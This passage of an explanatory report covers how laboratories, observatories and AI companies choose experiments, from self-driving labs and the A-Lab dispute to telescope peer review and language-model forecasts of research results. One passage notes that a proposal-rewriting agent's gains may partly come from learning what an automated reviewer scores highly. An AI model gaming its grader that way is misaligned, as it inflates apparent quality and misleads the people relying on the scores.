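| 4 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Each cheap test adds less information than the one before, because it partly repeats earlier results. Five of them give 0.45 bits, and their majority result is right about 84% of the time. The accurate test gives 0.53 bits for the same cost and is right 90% of the time. It would take seven cheap tests to provide at least as much information.

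The problem remains with a bigger budget. With 6 units, one cheap test and one accurate test give 0.57 bits, while six cheap tests give 0.50. A laboratory that always picked the most informative test per unit would run a cheap test first and then another, because the second would still give more bits per unit than the accurate test (0.100 against 0.091). It would then have too little left for the accurate test. To avoid this, it would need to compare whole plans for the budget, which takes far more calculation when there are many possible experiments.

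Assuming independent errors is also optimistic for machine learning proxies. A small model may rank two datasets wrongly because their order reverses at larger model sizes, in which case every seed at the small size will tend to give the same wrong answer. If all of the proxy test's errors were of this kind, five repeats would still give only 0.12 bits.

### How many experiments the loop saves

In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for measurements of how much automated experiment choice helps. They found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40% tried to benchmark performance. Their main measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. The reported values ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

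| Task | Variables | Compared with | Type of test | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palladium films | 4 | Random picks | Simulation fitted to real data | 100 |
| Tough barrel-shaped structures | 4 | Grid | Physical experiments | 18 or 56 |
| Light-emitting nanocrystals | 9 | Evenly spread sample | Physical experiments | 37.5 |
| Gold nanoparticles | 7 | Random picks | Physical experiments | 10 |
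| Stability of solar-cell films | 3 | Grid | Physical experiments | 2.5 |
| Synthesis temperature | 1 | Human experts | Simulation | 1.3 |

The barrel study has two values because the reduction in experiments depends on the target. The algorithm needed 18 times fewer experiments to match the grid's best structure, and 56 times fewer to match the best structure it found within a time budget.

The nanocrystal figure is more misleading. The researchers ran 150 evenly spread experiments, trained the algorithm on the results, and then beat the best of those results after four more rounds. Dividing 150 by 4 gives 37.5, but that leaves out the 150 experiments the algorithm learned from.

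Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven come from comparisons that used physical experiments for both the algorithm and the baseline. Most of the others come from replays, in which the algorithm picks from a table of already measured results. A replay needs no new experiments, so it can be repeated hundreds of times, but it limits the algorithm to the settings in the table. Selective publication could also inflate the median, since a team whose algorithm did no better than chance has less reason to publish.

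Random picks are a weak opponent in one way and a strong one in another. If *F*(*y*) is the share of all settings that give a result of *y* or less, the typical best result *y*<sub>n</sub> after *n* random picks satisfies

$$F(y_n)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ten random picks have about an even chance of including a setting from the top 7%, and a hundred have about an even chance of including one from the top 0.7%. These odds don't depend on the number of variables. So random picking works well only when many settings are nearly as good as the best.

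Adesiji and colleagues also compared the best results from algorithms and from random selection after equal numbers of experiments. The algorithms' advantage usually grew at first, peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then shrank as random selection caught up. The peak ranged from 1.1 times the random result in one set of mechanical tests to 23 times in a search for catalysts. In simulations, noise hardly changed the size of the peak, but it sharply increased the number of experiments needed to reach it when the best settings occupied a small region.

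### Against human chemists

Benjamin Shields and colleagues at Princeton published the best-known comparison of a Bayesian optimizer with human experts in 2021. They used a high-throughput system to measure the yield of one step in a drug candidate's synthesis under each of 1,728 combinations of conditions. Fifty expert chemists and engineers then played an online game in which each picked combinations and saw the measured yields. The researchers ran the optimizer 50 times on the same data, with up to 100 experiments per run.

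According to Adesiji and colleagues, the experts' yields were 15% higher than the optimizer's over the first five experiments, but the optimizer was ahead on average by the fifteenth. It consistently exceeded a 99% yield and found the best combination within 50 experiments, which none of the experts did. Fifty random combinations would have included the best one about 3% of the time.

The experts led early because they knew chemistry, while the optimizer started with random picks. This suggests using people, or something else with background knowledge, for the first few choices and an algorithm afterwards.

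In the study's *Peer Review File* (2021), a referee objected that the test in the first draft was unrealistically easy because it varied only five things, while chemists choose among millions of plausible combinations. The referee added that measuring all the outcomes beforehand defeats the purpose of an algorithm meant for searches too large to complete, and saw no evidence that the optimizer and a chemist working together would do better than either alone. The published version answers part of this criticism by adding two reactions that the team optimized in the laboratory. *A multi-objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization*, a later study, reports that an optimizer starting with no data beat the results of earlier human campaigns on two starting materials, within 15 and 24 experiments. But each of those searches again had only 1,728 options.

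### The A-Lab dispute

The closed loop depends on the laboratory interpreting each result correctly. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, is the best-known case in which outside scientists said this had not happened. Its robots mix and heat powders, then scan the product with X-rays. Software compares the scan with the pattern expected for the target material, decides whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. According to Chemistry World, its developers reported in late 2023 that it had made 41 new materials from 58 targets, a 71% success rate, in 17 days at about 21 experiments a day. Human intervention raised the total to 43.

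Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which two kinds of atom randomly share the same positions in the crystal. The A-Lab's predictions had assumed that each kind of atom had its own positions, which would have made the materials new.

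X-ray scans can't always distinguish these arrangements, especially when the two kinds of atom have similar numbers of electrons. A scan that can't distinguish them gives zero bits, in Lindley's terms, about whether the material is new, and repeating it doesn't help. Leeman and colleagues also criticized the laboratory for looking for evidence that the target was there without checking whether a mixture of known compounds explained the scan equally well.

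VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab project's leaders, conceded that a person could analyze the scans better than the software. He also offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, the developers said that by "novelty" they had meant absence from their databases, and their own inspection of the scans found that 12% were misattributed. The journal later published a correction, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

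The explanation about databases addresses only a small part of the criticism, because it covers only compounds that other chemists had reported after the A-Lab's data were compiled. Leeman and colleagues counted three of these. For most of the rest, they objected that the laboratory had not made the target at all, and they mostly used the A-Lab's own definition of novelty. The two sides still disagree widely about how many products the software misidentified.

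Both sides agree that the robots worked, and the dispute hardly concerns the rule for choosing recipes. But misread results also make later choices worse. When the software records a success that didn't happen, the laboratory stops working on that target and treats the recipe as a good one. The same problem arises in machine learning when a validation set shares pages with the training text. An automated search would keep choosing changes that exploit the overlap, and every round would strengthen the false conclusion.

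### Language models as the chooser

A Gaussian process uses only the numbers that the laboratory gives it. Several laboratories now choose experiments with a language model, which also contains some knowledge of chemistry before the first experiment. At the A-Lab, an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, according to Scientific American.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an especially large example in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments, and the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran them. The aim was to make a fluorescent protein cheaply, using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts for 78 recipes per plate, with four copies of each recipe. Software rejected any plate the robots could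 not make. After each round, GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an autonomous laboratory that tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The best one made the target protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per liter. The paper presents this result as evidence that autonomous laboratories can remove the bottleneck of slow iteration in biology.

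The study is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5 chooses experiments, because people changed several other things along the way. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the rival recipe. They had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Cost and yield both improved sharply in that round, and nobody can say how much each change contributed.

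The benchmark was a published recipe, so we don't know how well random picks or Bayesian optimization would have done with the same 29,527 tests. The six best recipes drew on 22 adjustable ingredients. If the rule of 10 to 20 experiments per variable held here, the advantage of choosing tests strategically over picking them at random would have peaked after 220 to 440 tests and been far smaller after 29,527. This is a rough extrapolation, because the rule comes from searches with at most ten variables.

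Smith and colleagues tested ways of picking among GPT-5's designs. In the first three rounds, another language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored each design. They used no scores in the next two rounds, and costs kept falling. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced recipes that performed well, so the researchers could not establish that the scoring helped.

Some of the gains came from better measurement. In the first round, copies of the same recipe on the same plate varied by more than 40%, and GPT-5 criticized this variation in its notes. Staff diluted some ingredients and reformulated others so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%. At 40% variation, the laboratory would have needed more than five times as many copies of each recipe to get equally precise averages.

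The plates were also an imperfect proxy, because the final comparison with the published recipe took place in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The table gives the protein yield of the six finalists in grams per liter.

| Recipe | Plate with 384 wells | Plate with 96 wells | Tube | Cost per gram in tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.66 | 3.04 | $422 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.86 | 3.01 | $425 |
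| C | 0.72 | 1.52 | 3.04 | $430 |
| D | 0.49 | 1.31 | 2.92 | $446 |
| E | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.77 | $466 |
| F | 0.53 | 2.00 | 2.75 | $470 |

The eventual winner had the lowest yield of the six finalists on the small-well plates used for screening. This shows why Smith and colleagues were right to retest a varied group of finalists instead of only the top scorer. The plates could still have been useful for rejecting bad recipes, because all six finalists were already among the strongest of thousands and their plate yields were noisy.

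GPT-5's clearest contribution was to suggest ingredients that were not on its list. Staff bought those that were commercially available, and several were in the best recipes. GPT-5 suggested some of the rival recipe's important ingredients before it had access to the paper, although its training data could have included information about them.

### What carries over to machine learning research

Machine learning researchers and autonomous laboratories face many of the same constraints. In autonomous laboratories, according to Smith and colleagues, ingredients and consumables cost more than staff, much as compute can cost more than agents in an AI laboratory. Results are noisy in both, and both run experiments in batches because waiting for each result would take too long. The 78 highest-scoring recipes for a plate will often be near-copies of one another, so testing them all would be much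 like repeating one experiment. A batch therefore needs its own scoring rule, which calculates information gain for the whole batch because the gains from separate experiments overlap.

Early results can also guide later decisions in both fields. Standard Bayesian optimization assumes a fixed procedure with a measurement at the end. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) extends it to procedures with several stages, so that the software can use an easily obtained intermediate measurement to decide what to do next. An AI laboratory uses intermediate results in the same way when it stops a weak training run after looking at its loss curve.

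The methods transfer most directly to problems such as hyperparameter tuning, where researchers can list the variables in advance. At 10 to 20 runs per variable, tuning ten hyperparameters would take 100 to 200 runs. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 90 million GPU-hours for experiments, this would use at most about 0.2% of the budget with proxies of 1,000 GPU-hours each, but between a quarter and half of it with proxies of 225,000 GPU-hours.

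Most research ideas don't fit into a fixed list of variables. A Gaussian process trained on learning rates and batch sizes can't predict the effect of a new kind of attention layer, because its search space doesn't include the layer. Adding the layer as a variable doesn't help much until the laboratory has tested it. GPT-5's suggested ingredients show that language models can widen a search, but each ingredient fitted the existing procedure and measurement, whereas a new training method often changes both.

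Machine learning researchers also lack a single agreed measure of success. Smith and colleagues could combine cost and yield into dollars per gram, but the best recipe still depended on the container. When they tried one of the best recipes, tuned for a single protein, on 12 others, only nine appeared at detectable levels. An AI laboratory cares about reasoning, coding, safety and the price of running the model, and a change that improves one of them can harm another. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these goals against each other before an algorithm can choose the laboratory's experiments.

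## How telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers allocate scarce time

Astronomers also have to choose between goals with no agreed measure of success. Nobody can say how many hours spent observing the first galaxies are worth an hour on a nearby planet's atmosphere. Observatories ask panels of scientists to rank requests for telescope time. Some observatories have kept the panels' grades for years, so researchers can measure how consistently experts choose when good proposals far outnumber the hours available.

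### A Webb proposal from call to observation

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the science operations of the James Webb Space Telescope and invites proposals for observing time once a year. For Cycle 6, the year of observations that starts in July 2027, astronomers submitted 3,639 proposals asking for 138,460 hours, 18 times the 7,700 hours available, according to STScI's news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. Demand is lower for the older Hubble telescope. For its latest cycle, STScI (2026) counted 780 observing proposals asking for 20,487 orbits of the Earth, about 7.5 times what was available.

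*JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes Webb's last completed round. The call for proposals ran from 1 August to mid-October 2025. Staff disqualified 75 proposals, for reasons such as altered templates or text that revealed the proposers' identities. Panels that never met graded most requests of up to 20 hours. Discussion panels graded most requests between 20 and 130 hours, and two executive committees graded the larger ones. Members of the discussion panels and committees first graded alone, then met to discuss and regrade only the top 30% to 35%.

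Each panel started with a number of hours proportional to the time astronomers had requested from it, and ranked its best proposals until they added up to twice that number. The final order also took into account the balance between topics and whether proposals would produce much the same science. STScI's director received the recommendations on 5 March 2026 and announced the results eight days later. Staff then began checking that each approved observation would work and that Webb had not already made it. Because this review comes after selection, they had to check 254 programs instead of 2,855. Observing started on 1 July, eleven months after the call.

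Webb can see any given target only at certain times of year, so staff schedule around these windows, and about 20% of the time in Cycle 5 will go to observations left over from earlier cycles. Approving more programs makes it easier to keep the telescope busy but harder to finish them on time. STScI cut the observing time it offered from 8,000 hours to 7,700 for Cycle 6 to reduce the number of leftover observations, according to its *JWST New Features and Updates*. A laboratory faces the same tradeoff when it decides how many approved experiments to keep waiting for processors.

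### Protecting different kinds of request

STScI divides Webb's observing hours into separate pools by request size, so a panel never has to compare a 10-hour program directly with a 200-hour one. The table shows the results for Cycle 5.

| Hours requested | Programs accepted | Hours awarded | Proposals per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 105 | 1,116 | 9.6 |
| 20 to 50 | 70 | 2,409 | 14.2 |
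| 50 to 130 | 40 | 3,054 | 11.3 |
| More than 130 | 10 | 1,430 | 11.1 |

If all proposals competed in a single list, a panel could approve about 13 average programs from the smallest pool in the time needed for one from the largest, and might never risk approving a large one. An AI laboratory could also set aside separate pools of compute for large and small experiments, so that large training runs don't crowd out small proxies, or the reverse.

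Directors also allocate some time at their own discretion. At the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile, an internal committee reviews requests for this time and the director general decides. The best-known use of discretionary time is the Hubble Deep Field, for which Robert Williams, then the director of STScI, pointed Hubble at a nearly empty-looking patch of sky for ten days in December 1995. Some astronomers had doubted that such a long exposure would reveal much, but the images showed about 3,000 galaxies, and Williams immediately made the data public. A panel would have found the idea hard to score because nobody could predict what the images would show.

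STScI grants some programs time for events that have not happened yet, such as the explosion of a star. The seven such programs in Cycle 5 can trigger a total of 31 observations that fit around the existing schedule and only one that disrupts it, so STScI limits disruptions as well as hours.

Accepted programs still differ in priority. At ALMA, an array of radio antennas in Chile, staff carry unfinished projects with the top grade into the next cycle and use projects with the lowest grade to fill gaps. At the European Southern Observatory (ESO), rank can determine which of two highly rated programs gets observed when both need the same moonlight and weather. Some computing clusters similarly let low-priority jobs run on idle processors and stop them when a more important job arrives.

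### Beam time and supercomputer hours

Synchrotrons are ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays, which scientists use to study materials and proteins. Users usually apply for eight-hour shifts at one of several dozen stations, and the station's staff check that the experiment is safe and feasible. Scientists who agree to publish their results generally pay nothing, while companies that keep theirs private pay for the time. Biologists often can't predict months ahead which protein crystals will be good enough to use. The European Synchrotron in Grenoble therefore lets several groups apply for one block of shifts and divide it among themselves, so the people with the latest results decide how to use the time.

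The main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva share the same beams, and the scarce resource is the capacity to record collisions. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and each of the two largest detectors can record only a few thousand of these events. Physicists have to agree on a list of rules for which events to keep, and groups studying different particles compete to get their rules on the list. The experiments also keep a small random sample of the events that the rules would discard, to check what the rules miss. An AI laboratory could check its own selection method in the same way, by training a few rejected candidates at full size.

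Supercomputers are the closest parallel to AI research because compute is the scarce input in both. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program awards up to 60% of the time on the leading machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Scientific panels judge the importance of each proposal, and specialists separately judge whether the code can make good use of thousands of processors at once. Applicants usually need test runs to show this, and can get the hours for them from a smaller discretionary pool. The small award provides evidence for the large one, as a proxy experiment does for a full training run. The centers can also take hours back from projects that fall behind, because unused processor time can't be saved for later.

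### How far independent panels agree

The obvious way to test a panel's consistency is to give the same proposals to a second panel. ESO had no such data, so Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, estimated how closely two panels would agree from about 15,000 proposals submitted over eight years. Usually six referees had graded each proposal independently before their panel met.

Two referees on the same panel agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a correlation of 0.22 between their grades. When one referee ranked a proposal in the top quarter, another also did so 34% of the time and placed it in the bottom quarter 18% of the time. Random grades would give 25% for each. Patat also split each panel into two groups of three and compared their average grades. The groups' top quarters overlapped by 43% and their top tenths by only 22%, although many astronomers believe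 that everyone recognizes the very best proposals.

To estimate the agreement between full panels, Patat assumed that each proposal has a true grade, the average that a very large number of referees would give, and that each referee adds random error. The model matches the data when the standard deviation of the errors is α = 1.7 times that of the true grades. If the errors are independent, the average grades of two panels with *n* referees each should have a correlation of about

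$$r_{\text{panels}} = \frac{n}{n + \alpha^2}$$

and the correlation between one panel's average and the true grade is the square root of this. For six referees the formula gives 0.67 between panels. Patat's simulation, which also allows for the different ways referees use the grading scale, gives 0.62.

The table combines Patat's simulated overlaps with values calculated from this formula. The last column gives how far the selected proposals exceed the average in true quality, as a share of what a perfect ranking would achieve.

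| Referees per panel | Overlap between two panels' top quarters | Share of the possible gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 51% |
| 3 | 45% | 71% |
| 6 | 55% | 82% |
| 20 | 70% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |

So two panels of six can disagree about almost half of their top quarter while each gets about four-fifths of the benefit of a perfect ranking. An astronomer who loses out can reasonably call the result partly luck, but drawing lots would do far worse. If research managers judge ideas no better than astronomers do, the first row of the table describes a laboratory where one manager ranks the experiments. Getting two more independent opinions would take little time compared with the compute at stake.

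The calculation's usefulness depends on how it defines quality. If most referees share a prejudice against unusual ideas, the true grade includes that prejudice, and adding referees will reproduce it more faithfully. Patat accepts that the idea of a true grade is debatable, since a proposal's value depends on what else astronomers know at the time.

Patat's model does fit one experiment on peer review in machine learning. In 2014 the organizers of NIPS, a leading conference in the field, gave 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, so their choices overlapped by 43%. The model predicts the same overlap for committees with three referees per paper.

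### Discussion, distributed review and anonymity

Until 2019, the ALMA telescope ranked proposals using panels that met in person, and each member assessed about 100 proposals. Since 2021 it has used distributed peer review for most proposals. Each team that submits one must name a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from other teams without meeting the other reviewers. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals.

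Two reviewers in the distributed system ranked a pair of proposals in the same order 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Panel members agreed equally often before their meetings. If grades are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, very close to the figure at ESO. After discussion, panel members agreed 63% to 71% of the time, but the spread in a typical proposal's rankings was only about 9% smaller than under distributed review. Agreement within a panel also doesn't show that a second panel would reach the same conclusion. Carpenter and Corvillón cite studies in which panels that had each reached agreement still made different choices.

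The top-ranked proposals covered an equally wide range of topics under both systems. That suggests meetings are not essential for a balanced program, although the study did not measure originality or the discoveries that came from the approved observations. Distributed review also makes quality harder to control. Reviewers who read a sample of each other's comments rated 10% of them as poor. At that rate, a team that receives ten reviews has about a 65% chance of getting at least one poor one.

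In 2018, Hubble became the first large telescope whose reviewers did not see proposers' names. Men's proposals had consistently succeeded more often than women's in the preceding years. In the first anonymous round, 8.7% of women's proposals won time, against 8.0% of men's. That difference amounts to about one proposal, since only about 40 succeeded, but the end of a long-standing gap favoring men is more persuasive. The share of awards going to people who had never led a Hubble program also rose markedly in later rounds.

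ALMA's results also suggest that applicants' names had affected rankings. Its most frequent applicants began to lose their advantage when ALMA scrambled the order of names on proposals, two years before it adopted distributed review. First-time applicants still received the poorest rankings under anonymous review, so part of their disadvantage probably comes from their proposals.

An AI laboratory would find it hard to copy this anonymity, because colleagues usually know whose idea they are reading. It might not want to, either, because a researcher's record of successful predictions is useful evidence about her next idea. Her reputation may reflect little more than seniority, but a laboratory that scores forecasts against results can use her record instead.

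### How AI companies divide research compute

AI companies publish far less about their choices. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave one of the fuller accounts in a 2025 podcast interview. He said that senior executives divide processors between research and products, the chief scientist and the head of research divide the research share, and a small team moves processors when projects wind down. An OpenAI survey asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would sacrifice to keep their coding agents, which implies that teams have some allocation. The company does not appear to ration agent time equally. In October, the top 10% of users each used about $23,000 a day at list prices, nearly ten times the median, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

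A protected pool is also less secure inside a company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that it had struggled to get compute. Outsiders can't check a company's promise the way they can add up the hours in Webb's pools from the published results.

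Companies can reallocate compute faster than observatories reallocate telescope time. An astronomer whose Webb proposal is rejected waits about a year for the next round, while OpenAI moved most of the compute freed by its restrictions on Astra to other models within a week. When a team can stop a run after a day, a poor choice wastes little, so small experiments need less careful review. Careful review matters most for the largest runs, which resemble a Webb program in both cost and delay. Fast reallocation also carries a risk that a manager will take processors away from a slow project before it has had time to show results.

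Competition between AI companies makes duplication harder to avoid. STScI publishes the programs it accepts, checks new ones against old observations, and will release 28% of the Cycle 5 data without an exclusive-use period. AI companies can't see their rivals' failed experiments, so several may run the same unsuccessful experiment.

The two systems also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. Telescope panelists lose nothing personally if a program they favored finds nothing. The loss falls on the public agencies that fund the telescope and on the astronomers whose proposals the panel rejected. In a company, the people who allocate compute also answer for the results, so they have a stronger reason to choose well. But they may also want to protect their own projects, which an observatory's conflict-of-interest rules would stop them from judging.

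### When proposals take no effort to write

Every system described so far assumes that writing a proposal takes enough work to deter weak ones, and AI is undermining that assumption. STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025) reported 2,935 Webb proposals requesting 101,751 hours in Cycle 5. In Cycle 6, the number of proposals rose by 24% and the hours requested by 36%. But the number of proposals had already grown by about 23% the year before, and AI is only one possible cause. Hubble received only about 50 more proposals in 2026 than in the previous cycle, and ALMA received slightly fewer in 2025 than in 2024.

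The evidence of abuse by individuals is better. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz list problems with generative AI, including invented references, among the reasons for disqualifications and warnings in Cycle 5. They warn that submitting more proposals does not raise the chance of success, and say that the people who submitted the most won nothing. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that one scientist had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. Since September 2025 it has limited each lead scientist to six applications a year.

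Patat's model gives a rough estimate of how receiving more proposals would affect the quality of those accepted. Suppose an observatory can accept one proposal in 12 and has six referees for each. The accepted proposals would be about 1.51 standard deviations better than the average in true quality. If AI doubled the number of proposals without changing their average quality, and the same referees had to read them all, each proposal would get three referees. The figure would be practically unchanged at 1.53, because having more proposals to choose from makes up for the noisier grades. With four times as many proposals, it would fall to 1.41. If the number doubled but all the extra proposals were hopeless, it would fall to about 1.31.

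More proposals do harm mainly when they are weak or when their number grows much faster than the capacity to review them. Observatories are already short of reviewers. For Cycle 6, STScI moved most requests for 20 to 50 hours to panels that don't meet, and it has warned this year's lead proposers that they may have to review in the next round. ALMA goes further and requires a team to do ten reviews for each proposal it submits. A scientist who had AI write 20 proposals would owe 200 reviews, which would be a deterrent only if AI didn't write the reviews too.

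Webb's method of dividing hours among panels has a different weakness. Each panel's share depends on the hours requested from it, so a field that submitted many extra proposals would take time from other fields, even if every extra proposal was rejected. An AI laboratory that gave each team compute in proportion to its queue would have the same problem, and agents can lengthen a queue overnight. A fixed allocation for each team avoids this, since a team's weak experiments then use up compute it could have used for better ones.

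Automated review is another possible response. In *AstroReview*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported that their system of AI agents identified genuinely accepted telescope proposals with an accuracy of 87%. When few proposals can succeed, even an accurate system may pass many that a panel would reject. For example, if a system passed 87% of the proposals a panel would accept and 13% of those the panel would reject, then at Webb's acceptance rate of about 9%, only about 40% of the proposals it passed would be ones the panel wanted. Such a system would help to shorten the list before people read it, but not to make the final choice.

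Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses the automated reviews to rewrite proposals, and the simulated acceptance rate of its drafts rose by 66% after two rounds. That rise may partly reflect the agent learning what an automated reviewer scores highly. A better draft can help one astronomer, but if every applicant used the same tool, there would still be only 7,700 hours of Webb time to award.

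## Predicting an experiment's result without running it

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can forecast machine learning results well enough to decide which experiments to run. An AI laboratory can check these forecasts by running the experiments, which makes its judgments easier to test than those of a telescope panel, where nobody finds out what the rejected observations would have shown.

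### What a forecast is worth

In Lindley's terms, an experiment gives a researcher zero bits of information if she already knows how it will turn out. A laboratory that could predict some of its results could skip those experiments and use the compute on others. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) treat prediction as part of experimental taste in *TasteVal*. They found that models had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise makes unavoidable.

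Even an unreliable forecast can be useful because it uses almost no compute. The table compares the small test of the duplicate filter with two forecasts that are right 64% and 77% of the time, assuming the filter has a 30% chance of helping.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Value (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker forecast | 64% | 26,000 | Almost none | 26,000 |
| Better forecast | 77% | 60,000 | Almost none | 60,000 |
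| Small test | 80% | 68,000 | 20,000 | 48,000 |

The better forecast has a higher net value than the test, and a team that has this forecast shouldn't run the test. If the errors are independent, the test would be worth less than 19,000 GPU-hours after a favorable forecast and less than 1,000 after an unfavorable one.

The team should run the test whatever the weaker forecast predicts. Under either forecast, a favorable result justifies adopting the filter and an unfavorable one justifies rejecting it, so the weaker forecast doesn't change the decision. It would still help a laboratory that has more ideas than it can test choose which ones to test.

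### Forecasts about published ideas

The accuracies of 64% and 77% come from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a language model descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers, with each pair taken from a single paper because different papers often use different settings and data. Every pair had at least three benchmarks, and the better idea was the one that won on more of them.

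Their system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that searched for and summarized related papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time, and other leading models did no better than chance even with the same search program. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model needs both strong general reasoning and recent knowledge of the field to benefit from the training.

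Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in language processing, with five experts voting on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%) and the system on 29 (64%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, picked out afterwards, raised the human total to 27 (60%). The standard error of the system's score is about seven percentage points, too large to show that it is better than the best experts. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so the study measured their quick intuition. It does show that quick expert opinion is a poor way to rank such ideas.

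Forecasting of this kind does not need a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards and used most of them to train an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the better idea in each pair. The model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, against 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. A version that also explained its choices was less accurate, at 71.35%.

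Their test was easier than most real choices in one respect, because it included only pairs whose scores differed by at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The entries in a pair also came from different papers, so some may have won because of better settings or more compute rather than a better idea. Both studies used published results, whereas a laboratory's own list of candidates contains many ideas that would never have reached a paper.

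### Choosing which program an agent runs

An AI agent has to choose among programs it has just written and not yet run. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this kind of choice on 18,438 pairs of candidate solutions to machine learning problems. Language models given a verified report on the data picked the better solution 61.5% of the time. An agent that made such predictions before checking its candidates converged six times as fast as agents that relied on running them, and its results were 6% better.

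In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added forecasting to an agent at Meta that builds a tree of programs. Normally, the agent modifies its best program so far, runs the new version and adds the score to the tree. Foster and colleagues had it write 15 modified versions at each step and run only the winner of a knockout tournament judged by a language model. For each pair, the model read both candidates' plans and code, along with the scores of programs the agent had already run. They asked the model only which candidate was better because language models had been unreliable at forecasting actual scores.

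In another variant, an agent first ran pilot experiments, limited to five minutes on a GPU. It typically trained a simplified candidate for fewer passes over the data or on only part of it. The model read the findings before choosing.

They tested both variants on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark drawn from published papers. Each agent had 24 hours on one GPU and attempted every task ten times. A score of 1 matches the best result published by the time the benchmark appeared, and 0 matches the worst agent's result. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and chose among them, so a stronger judge can't explain the gains.

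| Method | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 0.684 | 24 |
| Model reads plans, code and past scores | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Model also reads pilot results | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Run all 15 candidates and keep the best on validation | 0.748 | |

The last row is an upper bound for choosing one step at a time, since its 24 hours include only the running time of the winning candidates. The model that only read achieved 42% of that maximum gain, and the model with pilots achieved 70%. The pilots slowed the agent at first because they used GPU time at nearly every step, but the better choices more than made up for this by the end.

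The evidence for these gains is fairly limited. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either variant beat a run without forecasts about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals only just exclude 50%. Foster and colleagues used one agent design, one language model and one benchmark. They also did not count the time the model spent reading and choosing, which was about 40 minutes per run for the variant without pilots. Counting it lowers the score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

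A separate test helps to explain how a mediocre judge can be useful. On 1,000 pairs of candidates from 40 other tasks, three leading models picked the better one between 65% and 67% of the time without running anything. A five-minute pilot raised the accuracy to 79%, and a four-hour pilot to only 84%. If forecasts and results follow a joint normal distribution, then choosing the candidate with the best forecast captures on average a share *r* of the gain from choosing perfectly, where

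$$r = \sin\big(\pi\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

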